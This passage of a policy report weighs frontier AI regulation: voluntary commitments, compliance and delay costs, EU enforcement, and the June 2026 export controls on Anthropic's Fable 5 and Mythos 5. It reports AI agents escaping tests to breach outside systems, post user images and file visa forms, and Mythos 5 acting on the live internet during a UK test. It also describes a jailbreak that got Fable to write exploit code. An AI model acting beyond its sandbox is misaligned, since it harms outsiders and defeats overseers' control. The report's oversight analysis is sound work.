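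| A Claude model submits visa applications | May and August 2026 | Anthropic, in late September | 9 October |

Both companies disclosed what they found fairly quickly, but they took a long time to find it. A 72-hour reporting deadline, like the one the FRONTIER Act would set, wouldn't have shortened that delay unless the law also required companies to monitor their tests. A deadline might have led Anthropic to report the visa case sooner, since it told the State Department at least eight days after discovering it, but only if the law counted filling in a government form as losing control of a model.

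The known incidents are also a small sample. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios story *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, many of them not yet public. These episodes include failed attempts and tests in which the company was trying to make a model misbehave, and most aren't known to have hurt anyone. But some did affect outsiders. OpenAI's agents had put 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website.

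### Whether anyone broke a promise

These incidents are weak evidence of whether companies keep their word. The first of the 2023 promises was to red-team models for dangers that included hacking, and OpenAI and Anthropic were doing that when the models got out. The failure was in what the commitments left out, since none of the eight covered how to contain a model during a test.

A statute written in 2023 would probably have left out the same thing, so companies' role in writing their own promises does not explain the omission well. Critics of voluntary policy may still be right that, in general, companies use that role to leave out whatever would be inconvenient. Government testers had trouble too. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving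 our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The incidents do count against the more optimistic claim that developers can be left to supervise themselves because they know their systems best. Developers do know more about their systems than anyone else, but Anthropic searched its own logs only after a rival's embarrassment prompted it to. A developer that has never searched its logs has nothing to disclose, so outsiders can't distinguish it from one with a clean record.

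### What companies did without being forced

Some evidence also supports voluntary commitments. Five frontier developers have signed testing agreements with CAISI, though no law required it. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said the same month that work with CAISI and its British counterpart had led it to redesign some of its safeguards. Since both companies chose what to announce, these cases can't show how often developers ignore findings.

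Companies have also accepted delays. Anthropic held back the general release of Mythos because the model was so good at finding security flaws. But in April the company was investigating a report that outsiders had gained access to the model through one of its contractors, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6, but it did so at the government's request, which makes it a weaker example of voluntary restraint.

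The companies' most expensive steps affected training. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models and kept its largest planned run on hold, and in September it announced another pause. Anthropic had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in the spring, before any of this was public, and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The companies reported these steps themselves, but a firm that only wanted to look careful could have chosen less expensive ones.

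The leading developers do a good deal that no law requires, and they do more after something has gone wrong, so voluntary commitments aren't empty. But the developers haven't shown that they do these things consistently, or that anyone could tell if they stopped.

### Why a company would comply

Reputation is the most obvious motive for keeping voluntary commitments. It works when the public can find out about a failure, as it did with Hugging Face because the victim noticed and said so, but it is weaker when nobody outside the company knows. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed breaches that the victims had missed, but it did so nine days after OpenAI had admitted to something worse, and going first would have been harder. In the 2025 study, companies also tended to score worst on things that outsiders can't see. However, the study counted only published evidence, so the results would have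 shown this pattern to some extent even if companies were equally careful about everything.

Customers push companies to make safer products but have little reason to care about a test. OpenAI found that the setup it uses for ordinary ChatGPT users reduced a model's tendency to break into computer systems by a factor of more than 100. A bank using that version could reasonably decide that the July breach didn't concern it.

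An insurer could require a developer to adopt certain safeguards before selling it a policy, much as fire insurers have done with sprinklers. The insurer would have to be able to estimate the risk and be willing to cover it, since an insurer that doesn't cover AI has no reason to inspect it. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several American insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, wanted regulators' permission to exclude AI from some business policies.

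Investors don't want lawsuits or a government order that takes a product off the market, but they also don't want to fall behind. OpenAI says its pause came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". How investors weigh these risks depends on what competitors are doing. A developer would lose much less by pausing if every other developer paused too. Anthropic seems to agree, since it has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry, which amounts to saying that its own restraint won't be enough.

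The remaining motive, fear of regulation, may be the strongest. A company that expects Congress to act has a reason to show that a law is unnecessary, or to get its own practices written into one. The timing in 2026 is consistent with this motive. The six companies that signed the accord in September accepted dates for it only in December, a month after Democrats won Congress and in the same week that members introduced or published two of the strictest bills so far. Timing can't prove the motive, and the incidents were also putting pressure on the companies. But if voluntary commitments work because companies fear a law, they will weaken when a law looks unlikely. The 2025 study covers only the period up to December 2024, when the administration that had obtained the promises was still in office. Nobody has repeated the scoring for the period after it left, when the promises were still formally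 in place but the White House had other priorities.

The government can also pressure companies. After the visa incident, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force declared that reporting was "not optional" for any AI company, though Curi and colleagues point out that the leaders named no penalty. A developer might well comply anyway, given what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic's models in June, but that would be weak evidence that companies keep voluntary commitments, because the company would be responding to a threat.

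### What the accord's deadlines can reveal

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, aimed at the right companies, and publicly verifiable. The September accord is better than the 2023 promises on the first two. It has had deadlines since December, and it applies to only six companies. It is hardly better on verification. The researchers suggest that each company publish a progress report six months after making a commitment, which for the accord would mean the end of March 2027. The accord's published deadlines include no similar report.

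The tasks due by 31 December, such as hiring an auditor, are easy and closely watched. If any of the six companies misses a deadline, that will therefore be strong evidence against relying on the accord, whereas all six meeting their deadlines will be only weak evidence in its favour.

Outsiders will learn more from the details of a company's audit than from the dates. If the company names its auditor, they can check whether that firm also sells it advice. If it publishes what the auditor will examine, they can see whether the audit covers only finished products or also training and internal tests, where this year's worst known incidents began.

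The minimum standards due on 31 January could be a better test. A useful standard would require live monitoring of any test in which a capable model could reach the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted similar rules since the summer, so they could easily include them in the standard. Whether Meta, Google, Nvidia and xAI do the same would be more informative. However, the standards are internal, so the public may never see them.

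None of these deadlines requires a company to act on bad news. Companies will find the accord harder to keep when an auditor objects to a model they are about to sell.

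## What rules cost and whether they slow American developers

A law could hold developers to promises they now make voluntarily, but they would have to pay for staff, paperwork, tests and audits. They could also lose money through delayed releases and legal uncertainty. Most published estimates cover only the paperwork and tests, which are probably the smaller part of the total cost.

### Staff and paperwork

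In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the reporting duty in Biden's order. Companies with the largest models or computing clusters would have had to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across no more than 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided the total among all 15 and got 333 hours each. If the rule had covered only five companies, the average would have been 1,000 hours.

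The US Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups said the official figure was much too low. Rinehart suspected the same and asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours. Claude's estimate was more than three times the official figure, but ChatGPT's was below it and Grok's was only slightly above, so the exercise is weak evidence that the official figure for this rule was too low.

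Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used the same method on an early draft of New York's RAISE Act, which included regular outside audits. The chatbots' estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours. Rinehart interprets this range as a sign that the law's costs are unpredictable, but it may only show that chatbots are bad at estimating them.

Legislatures haven't estimated developers' costs much better. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) expected SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, to cost the state's justice department about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants, but gave no figure for developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called an earlier bill, SB 1047, "not onerous", partly because it covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. That threshold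 is a reason to think developers could afford to comply, but it doesn't show how much they would pay.

None of these figures comes from a company's accounts, and official estimates can be too low or too high. In a 2018 review, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found one paperwork estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Still, even the highest figure for the RAISE draft, 2,810 hours, is modest. That time would cost about $1.1 million at $395 an hour, the contract rate Rinehart quotes for software engineers.

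### Tests and audits

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs for general-purpose models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules, based its estimate on a European Parliament draft that was more demanding than the law the EU eventually passed. It assumed that a developer would add five staff for three months, at San Francisco salaries, to evaluate a model trained with 10²⁴ operations. That work would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. Outside evaluators would charge between €100,000 and €410,000, and documentation and quality management would cost €360,000.

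For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the total cost is about €1.4 million, or 0.07 per cent of an estimated investment of €2 billion. The share rises to 1.34 per cent for a model trained with a hundredth as many operations.

| Rule | Estimated cost to one developer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department reporting rule | 333 hours a year | Official total, split among 15 companies |
| The same rule | 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year | Three chatbots |
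| Early draft of the RAISE Act | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year | Chatbots |
| European Parliament's draft | €0.8 million to €1.4 million per model | Extra staff, outside evaluation and documentation |

The Future Society's percentages are probably too low. Its investment figure includes the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for other models. It also priced outside evaluation like an ordinary product audit, but a convincing biology trial or a new set of very long tasks would cost much more. Even at ten times the estimate, the cost would still be under 1 per cent of the investment in the largest model.

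*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats a much higher estimate, that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17 per cent of the cost of an AI system. It dates from 2021, before the EU had written any rules for general-purpose models, and concerns individual AI systems, which are usually far cheaper to build than general-purpose models. A €400,000 compliance bill would be about 17 per cent of the cost of a €2.4 million project but 0.02 per cent of a €2 billion one.

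### What a frontier developer spends

The most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Cottier, of the research group Epoch AI, projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. The final training run is a small part of what developers spend on research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, with only about $500 million of it going to final runs.

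Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If filings, tests and an audit cost $10 million a year, that would equal a little over two hours of this spending, at about $4.5 million an hour. The same $10 million would be 2 per cent of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue and 20 per cent for one with $50 million.

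AI developers may find it harder to spare skilled people than money. Epoch AI put Anthropic's revenue at about $14 million per employee in May. That figure is an average, so hiring a compliance lawyer wouldn't cost the company $14 million in sales. But if testing took an experienced researcher away from model development for three months, the company could lose much more than the researcher's salary.

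### Who falls under the thresholds

Most start-ups would not face these costs. California and New York use the same compute test in their frontier laws, and both define a "large" developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York also exempts accredited universities doing academic research. A company is a frontier developer only if it has trained a frontier model or started to, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A start-up that only sells a legal research tool built on Claude would therefore not count as one.

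A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model (trains it further for a particular use) is harder to classify. Both states count the computing used for the original training as well as the fine-tuning, so if the original model was above the threshold, the start-up might count as the developer of a new frontier model. It would not be a large developer unless its revenue passed $500 million.

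A threshold based only on compute also covers more companies every year. In December 2023 The Future Society counted two models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. By early 2025 the count was 30, according to an Epoch AI update cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). Epoch AI warns that regulators will have to cope with many models or keep raising the threshold. American bills that add a revenue or spending test mostly avoid this problem.

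Open-weight developers get no general exemption. According to Biometric Update, Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would have banned any release, open or closed, unless the developer was complying with its requirements. A company the size of Meta or Nvidia could easily afford the paperwork, but an open-weight developer may earn nothing directly from a model and so have no sales to cover the cost of each review. It also can't monitor copies on other people's computers, so a law that required monitoring after release would in effect ban open weights.

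AI may reduce some of these costs. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests that Congress could pass rules that take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work, which would especially help start-ups. That makes sense for routine documentation. For rules on catastrophic risks, though, this approach could delay regulation until the more capable models that pose the danger already exist. Using AI to draft reports faster also would not shorten a mandatory waiting period.

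### Fines and legal uncertainty

The 2025 bill's minimum penalty of $1 million a day may now be too low to deter the largest companies. It is less than 1 per cent of what Anthropic spends on computing in a day, although Biometric Update thought it "high enough to bite even the sector's largest companies". A company with $50 million in yearly revenue would owe all of it after 50 days. A fine set as a percentage of revenue, as in the EU, would be fairer to small firms and deter large ones more.

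Unclear duties can cost developers more than fines. Rinehart objected that the RAISE draft required audits and separately barred companies from releasing "unreasonably" risky models. A developer could therefore pass its audit and still lose in court. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), NetChoice, a technology industry group, warned that the audits and data sharing in the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan could put trade secrets at risk. If an auditor leaked a training method to a rival, the damage could be many times the audit fee.

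Nobody has a good estimate of these losses, or of how much a clear law would save developers by replacing improvised orders like the one Anthropic received in June.

### What a delay costs

Kinniment and colleagues found that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

| Length of delay | Doublings | Growth in task length |
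|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.27 | 1.2 times |
| 45 days | 0.41 | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| 18 months | 5 | 32 times |

Suppose that, with no mandatory wait before release, the best model on sale could do tasks that take a person 24 hours. If every release had to wait 30 days, the best model on sale could do tasks of about 20 hours, or 18 hours if the wait were 45 days.

A hold like this delays the release but not the research, because the developer can work on its next model during the review. The delays also don't accumulate, so after three years of 30-day reviews, customers would still be only 30 days behind.

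The SAFE AI Act would require a review before internal use, which could also slow research. A developer might build a new model every four months and rely on each one to build the next. If all its research stopped for a month during each review, the cycle would take five months and the doubling time for task length would rise from 3.6 to 4.5 months. Over a year, task length would grow about sixfold instead of tenfold. This is an extreme case, since researchers could keep working with the previous model, but it shows why a delay before internal use matters more than a delay before sale.

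Delay is also likely to cost a large developer much more than paperwork does. If a company has annual revenue of $36 billion and a new model would raise that by 10 per cent, a month's delay would cost it $300 million in revenue. A government that wants to keep the burden low should therefore hire enough reviewers. Spending even $20 million a year on extra staff would be worthwhile if it prevented a single month of delay.

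The same arithmetic also counts against writing rules slowly. If the best models could do 24-hour tasks on the day the president signed the SAFE AI Act, the trend would take them to 768-hour tasks, or more than four months of full-time work, by the time most of its measures took effect 18 months later. If 30 days is a serious loss to customers, then 18 months is a very long time to leave a known danger unregulated.

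These figures depend on the trend in benchmark results. Naam found that the length of tasks models could handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than projected from METR's results. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time. If the doubling time for useful work were seven months, a 30-day wait would mean giving up about 10 per cent in task length, and 18 months would bring a sixfold increase instead of a 32-fold one.

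### What has happened in Europe

The EU AI Act is the closest thing to a real test of whether binding rules slow frontier developers. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Act doesn't require approval before release, so it provides evidence about the cost of disclosure and risk management but little about the cost of licensing.

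Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the code of practice, a voluntary document that explains how to comply with the EU AI Act, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses the code must still follow the law and show its compliance in some other way.

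For the first year, the Commission's AI Office could only talk to developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order changes (Gao, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). It can also restrict access to a model and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026).

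Enforcement has been gentle so far. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and supervision before that was "very cooperative", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents developers, so this is a fairly credible account of how light the burden was. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and the Commission did not send them to every developer because it was already in close contact with some.

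The EU is just beginning to face harder cases. In October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had broken into other organizations' systems, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It isn't clear that the AI Act covers a model that escapes during a test. The EU's model evaluation unit also had only 36 people in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That would be a serious problem if every new model needed the unit's approval.

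It is hard to find a frontier model that a company has kept out of Europe because of these rules. The best-known delays had other causes. In 2024 Apple held back some AI features in the EU because of a competition law. Meta withheld models that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation while it was arguing with privacy regulators. Europeans had trouble getting access to Anthropic's Mythos because Anthropic had restricted the model everywhere. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes the Commission pressing Anthropic for access before the Commission had the power to require it.

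Progress also didn't visibly slow once the duties began. METR's estimate of the doubling time was about seven months in March 2025, before the European duties took effect, and it is now about half that. Investment grew enormously over the same period, so the rules may have slowed progress slightly without anyone noticing. The duties were also mild, and some largely described what companies already did. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same pattern in American states, where modest bills that mirror industry practice have become law and stricter ones have failed. The European and state experience is therefore good evidence that developers can bear modest duties, but it can't show that they could bear strict ones.

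### The lead over China

A 30-day hold would take up about a sixth of the six-month American lead that CAISI found in July, and a 45-day hold about a quarter, but only for models on sale. A hold might also delay Chinese competitors, who can train their own models on an American model's answers once it is public.

The commercial gap is wider. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. Revenue understates Chinese competition, because people can use China's open-weight models without paying the developer. But revenue pays for computing, and a company with ten times the income can absorb a few million dollars of compliance costs without falling behind.

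China regulates its developers too. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China if their service could influence public opinion. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. These rules are mainly about political control and illegal content. They exempt research and products not offered to the public in China, so they affect a product's launch more than its development.

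Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite having to register, which suggests that a mandatory check need not be ruinous. The checks may still have slowed them, but American export controls have also limited China's access to advanced chips, so nobody can tell how much of the remaining gap comes from Chinese regulation.

### How to tell whether a rule slowed progress

A short delay won't be detectable in public benchmarks. A 30-day hold would reduce the length of the tasks the best public model can complete by less than a fifth, which is well within METR's margin of error for a single strong model. A rule that slowed research itself would be easier to detect, because the effect would grow every year. The most convincing sign would be that task length took longer to double for developers under the rule but not for those outside it.

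Release dates would be better evidence of short delays. If a company launched the same model in Japan in March and in the United States in May, and the only difference was a pending review, the rule probably delayed the American launch by two months. A company's statement that regulation had caused the delay would be much weaker evidence, since the model might not have been ready.

Researchers could also look for companies that stay just below a threshold. If several developers stopped training at slightly under 10²⁶ operations, or kept their revenue just short of $500 million, the rule would be changing what they built. A fall in the number of new companies training large models would be less clear evidence, because the cost of computing could also cause it.

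Congress could make delays from federal review much easier to measure by requiring the reviewing agency to record when a developer submitted a model, when the developer considered it ready and when the review ended. The agency could publish the average wait each year without revealing anything about a particular model.

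## Whether government should hold the power to stop a model

Some people who think frontier models could be dangerous still don't want officials to have the power to block them. They doubt that the government has the skill to judge a model, and they expect officials to use the power against companies they dislike. The second worry became less hypothetical in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models.

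### What a testing agency would need

The size of a testing agency would depend mostly on how many models it had to review at once. Suppose five developers each finish four important models a year, and the agency has 30 days with each one. It would be reviewing fewer than two on an average day, but rivals often release models within weeks of one another, so it might need to review four at once. If each review took 20 people to cover hacking, biology, chemistry and the model's own behavior, the agency would need 80 testers, as well as lawyers, security staff and people to design new tests.

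The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, reports more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, puts the staff of CAISI, its US counterpart, at roughly 30. He also cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year. That is close to the British budget, at $1.30 to the pound, and to what Anthropic spends on computing in about 19 hours.

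The number of tests each body has run is a poor guide to its ability, because a quick run of a standard benchmark and a month of expert attacks could each count as one test. DSIT, Britain's science and technology department, says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, while CAISI counts more than 40 evaluations.

Computing can also be a large expense. The British institute warned in July that cheaper tests may understate how well a model can hack, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If testers let a model try 500 tasks ten times each, at $100 an attempt, they would spend $500,000. Testing 20 models this way would use up CAISI's budget for 2026. The British institute has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion.

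Some tests also need classified computers, and any test of hacking needs a network the model can't escape. Despite Britain's spending, Mythos 5 reached the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Federal pay is another difficulty, since the top ordinary salary is a little under $200,000 and a senior researcher at a frontier developer can earn several times that. Rasser would let the agency pay above the normal scale and borrow staff from the NSA and the national laboratories.

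The British institute shows that a government can hire people who are good at this work. But it relies on agreements with developers and can't block a release, so its record doesn't show whether companies would stay as open with testers who could stop a product.

Doubt about the government's skill is therefore a good reason not to give CAISI a large role in approving models next year, but it isn't a permanent objection. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while building up the government's capacity. Congress could fund the testers now and decide later whether the government should have the power to stop a model.

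### How the Commerce Department stopped two models

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for defending computer networks, while Fable 5 was for general use. Only Fable's safeguards therefore kept the public from using some of the strongest hacking capabilities of any model.

Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government learned of their report, and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model and that the company refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary, later said that Anthropic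 was under export controls within two hours of refusing (Stan, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, 2026).

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, received at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, required Anthropic to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

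On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would fall into the wrong hands (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

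By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research.

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it needs a licence for something other companies may do without one. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

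This letter rested on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation covering exports that could reach the military intelligence services of particular countries.

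Both are an awkward fit. A customer in Toronto who types a question into Fable receives an answer, but the model never leaves Anthropic's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had not treated remote use of software as an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's best reply, that foreigners could copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers, but finds little support for it in the existing rules. The regulation about the intelligence services of a few countries is also an odd basis for cutting off all foreigners.

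No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The 2018 act also exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies.

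### Whether the danger was real

A senior administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the export controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow trick that had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, Chinese intelligence had little need for Fable to find them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed the company in an open letter. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release.

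Anthropic ran those comparisons itself, but it named the models, so others could check the results. The government never published its evidence. Officials might reasonably have feared that attackers would extend the trick to more dangerous tasks. That fear would have made a weekend-long precaution easy to defend, but eighteen days is harder to justify, particularly since Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

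The procedure was poor even if the danger was real. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked who had assessed the risk, he pointed to CAISI. He denied that the decision was based on a phone call, but wouldn't confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

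### What the episode implies for a blocking power

Opponents of a blocking power can point to the government's earlier dispute with Anthropic, the target of the June order. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking capabilities. Officials relied on a law meant for other purposes, and opponents can argue that a law written for AI would make such orders easier to issue and give judges less reason to object.

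Supporters of a statute reply that officials are already acting without one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration has already created a licensing regime in its worst form, with no criteria and no warning. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that without broader safety rules, the department may have only private, one-off orders to use. Kessler told the House that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary scheme. Michael said in October that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line.

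Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a fair statutory process. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* condemns the order from a free-market position but also calls for Congress to pass a law with clear standards and civilians in charge.

The second argument is stronger, but it assumes that officials would obey the criteria, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives some reason to doubt that. The supply-chain law is about adversaries sabotaging military systems, but officials applied it to Anthropic, an American company that had argued with them about contract terms. In August Judge Rita Lin struck down the supply-chain label, ruling that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on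 Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says of the official justification that "the record is slim".

A court did restrain the government, but only six months after the designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that another court had refused to pause the label in the meantime, describing the harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained". Six months is most of a frontier model's commercial life, so a right to sue would do a developer little good unless the court had to rule within days or weeks.

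### Drug approval and the cost of delay

The FDA is the usual model for approval before release, and its history shows what both kinds of mistake can cost.

In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. At the time, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence, and each request restarted the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide but only about 17 in the United States, where it never went on general sale. Kelsey kept it off the market through the FDA's power to object, before Congress required every new drug to have FDA approval.

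Slow reviews also do harm, because patients die waiting for drugs that work. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and review times roughly halved over the following decade. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper bound for the years of life lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons was 56,000. By these figures, faster reviews saved at least two and a half times as many years of life as they took.

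That result doesn't carry over to frontier AI, because a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it. If a model helped someone start an epidemic that killed a million people with an average of 30 years left to live, the loss would be 30 million years of life, nearly a hundred times the highest estimate of the years saved by faster drug reviews. If quicker AI releases brought benefits as large as that estimate, a rise of about one percentage point in the chance of such an epidemic would cancel them, and nobody can measure that chance precisely enough to detect such a rise.

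An AI agency would also lack the kind of evidence the FDA reviews. A drug company typically submits trials on hundreds or thousands of patients, and the drug stays the same after approval. An AI developer can change its safeguards every week, and users keep finding new uses for a model. As with drugs, though, money for reviewers can shorten the wait for approval without lowering the standard.

### What happened when Boeing checked its own planes

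The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new airliner, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. During development Boeing made the software about four times as powerful, and key FAA officials didn't know. In October 2018 a faulty reading set it off, and a Lion Air flight crashed into the sea. The FAA then estimated that without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the planes keep flying. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight also crashed, and the two crashes killed 346 people in total. China and the European Union grounded the plane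 before the FAA did.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents from this group said they had felt undue pressure. But the FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing without them would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

An AI regulator would be tempted to rely on developers in the same way, because developers have the skilled people, the computers and the logs. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would work for separate firms, unlike Boeing's checkers, but developers would still choose and pay them. The SAFE AI Act's proposed government evaluators would be even less like Boeing's checkers, provided there were enough of them to do more than read what the developers gave them.

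Boeing's case suggests that a regulator with the power to block a product may also be too reluctant to use it. The FAA had clear legal power to ground the plane and an estimate that more people would die, but it still held back from acting against the country's largest aircraft maker. A regulator might hesitate in the same way to block a company the economy depends on, even if it is too quick to block one the president dislikes.

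A fully informed FAA would probably have caught the flaw, because aircraft engineers know how to assess a system that relies on a single sensor. AI tests are much less mature, so even a fully informed regulator might misjudge a model. Delegation doesn't always end badly, however. American airlines went almost sixteen years, from 2009 to early 2025, without a major crash, while manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work.

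### Safeguards on a blocking power

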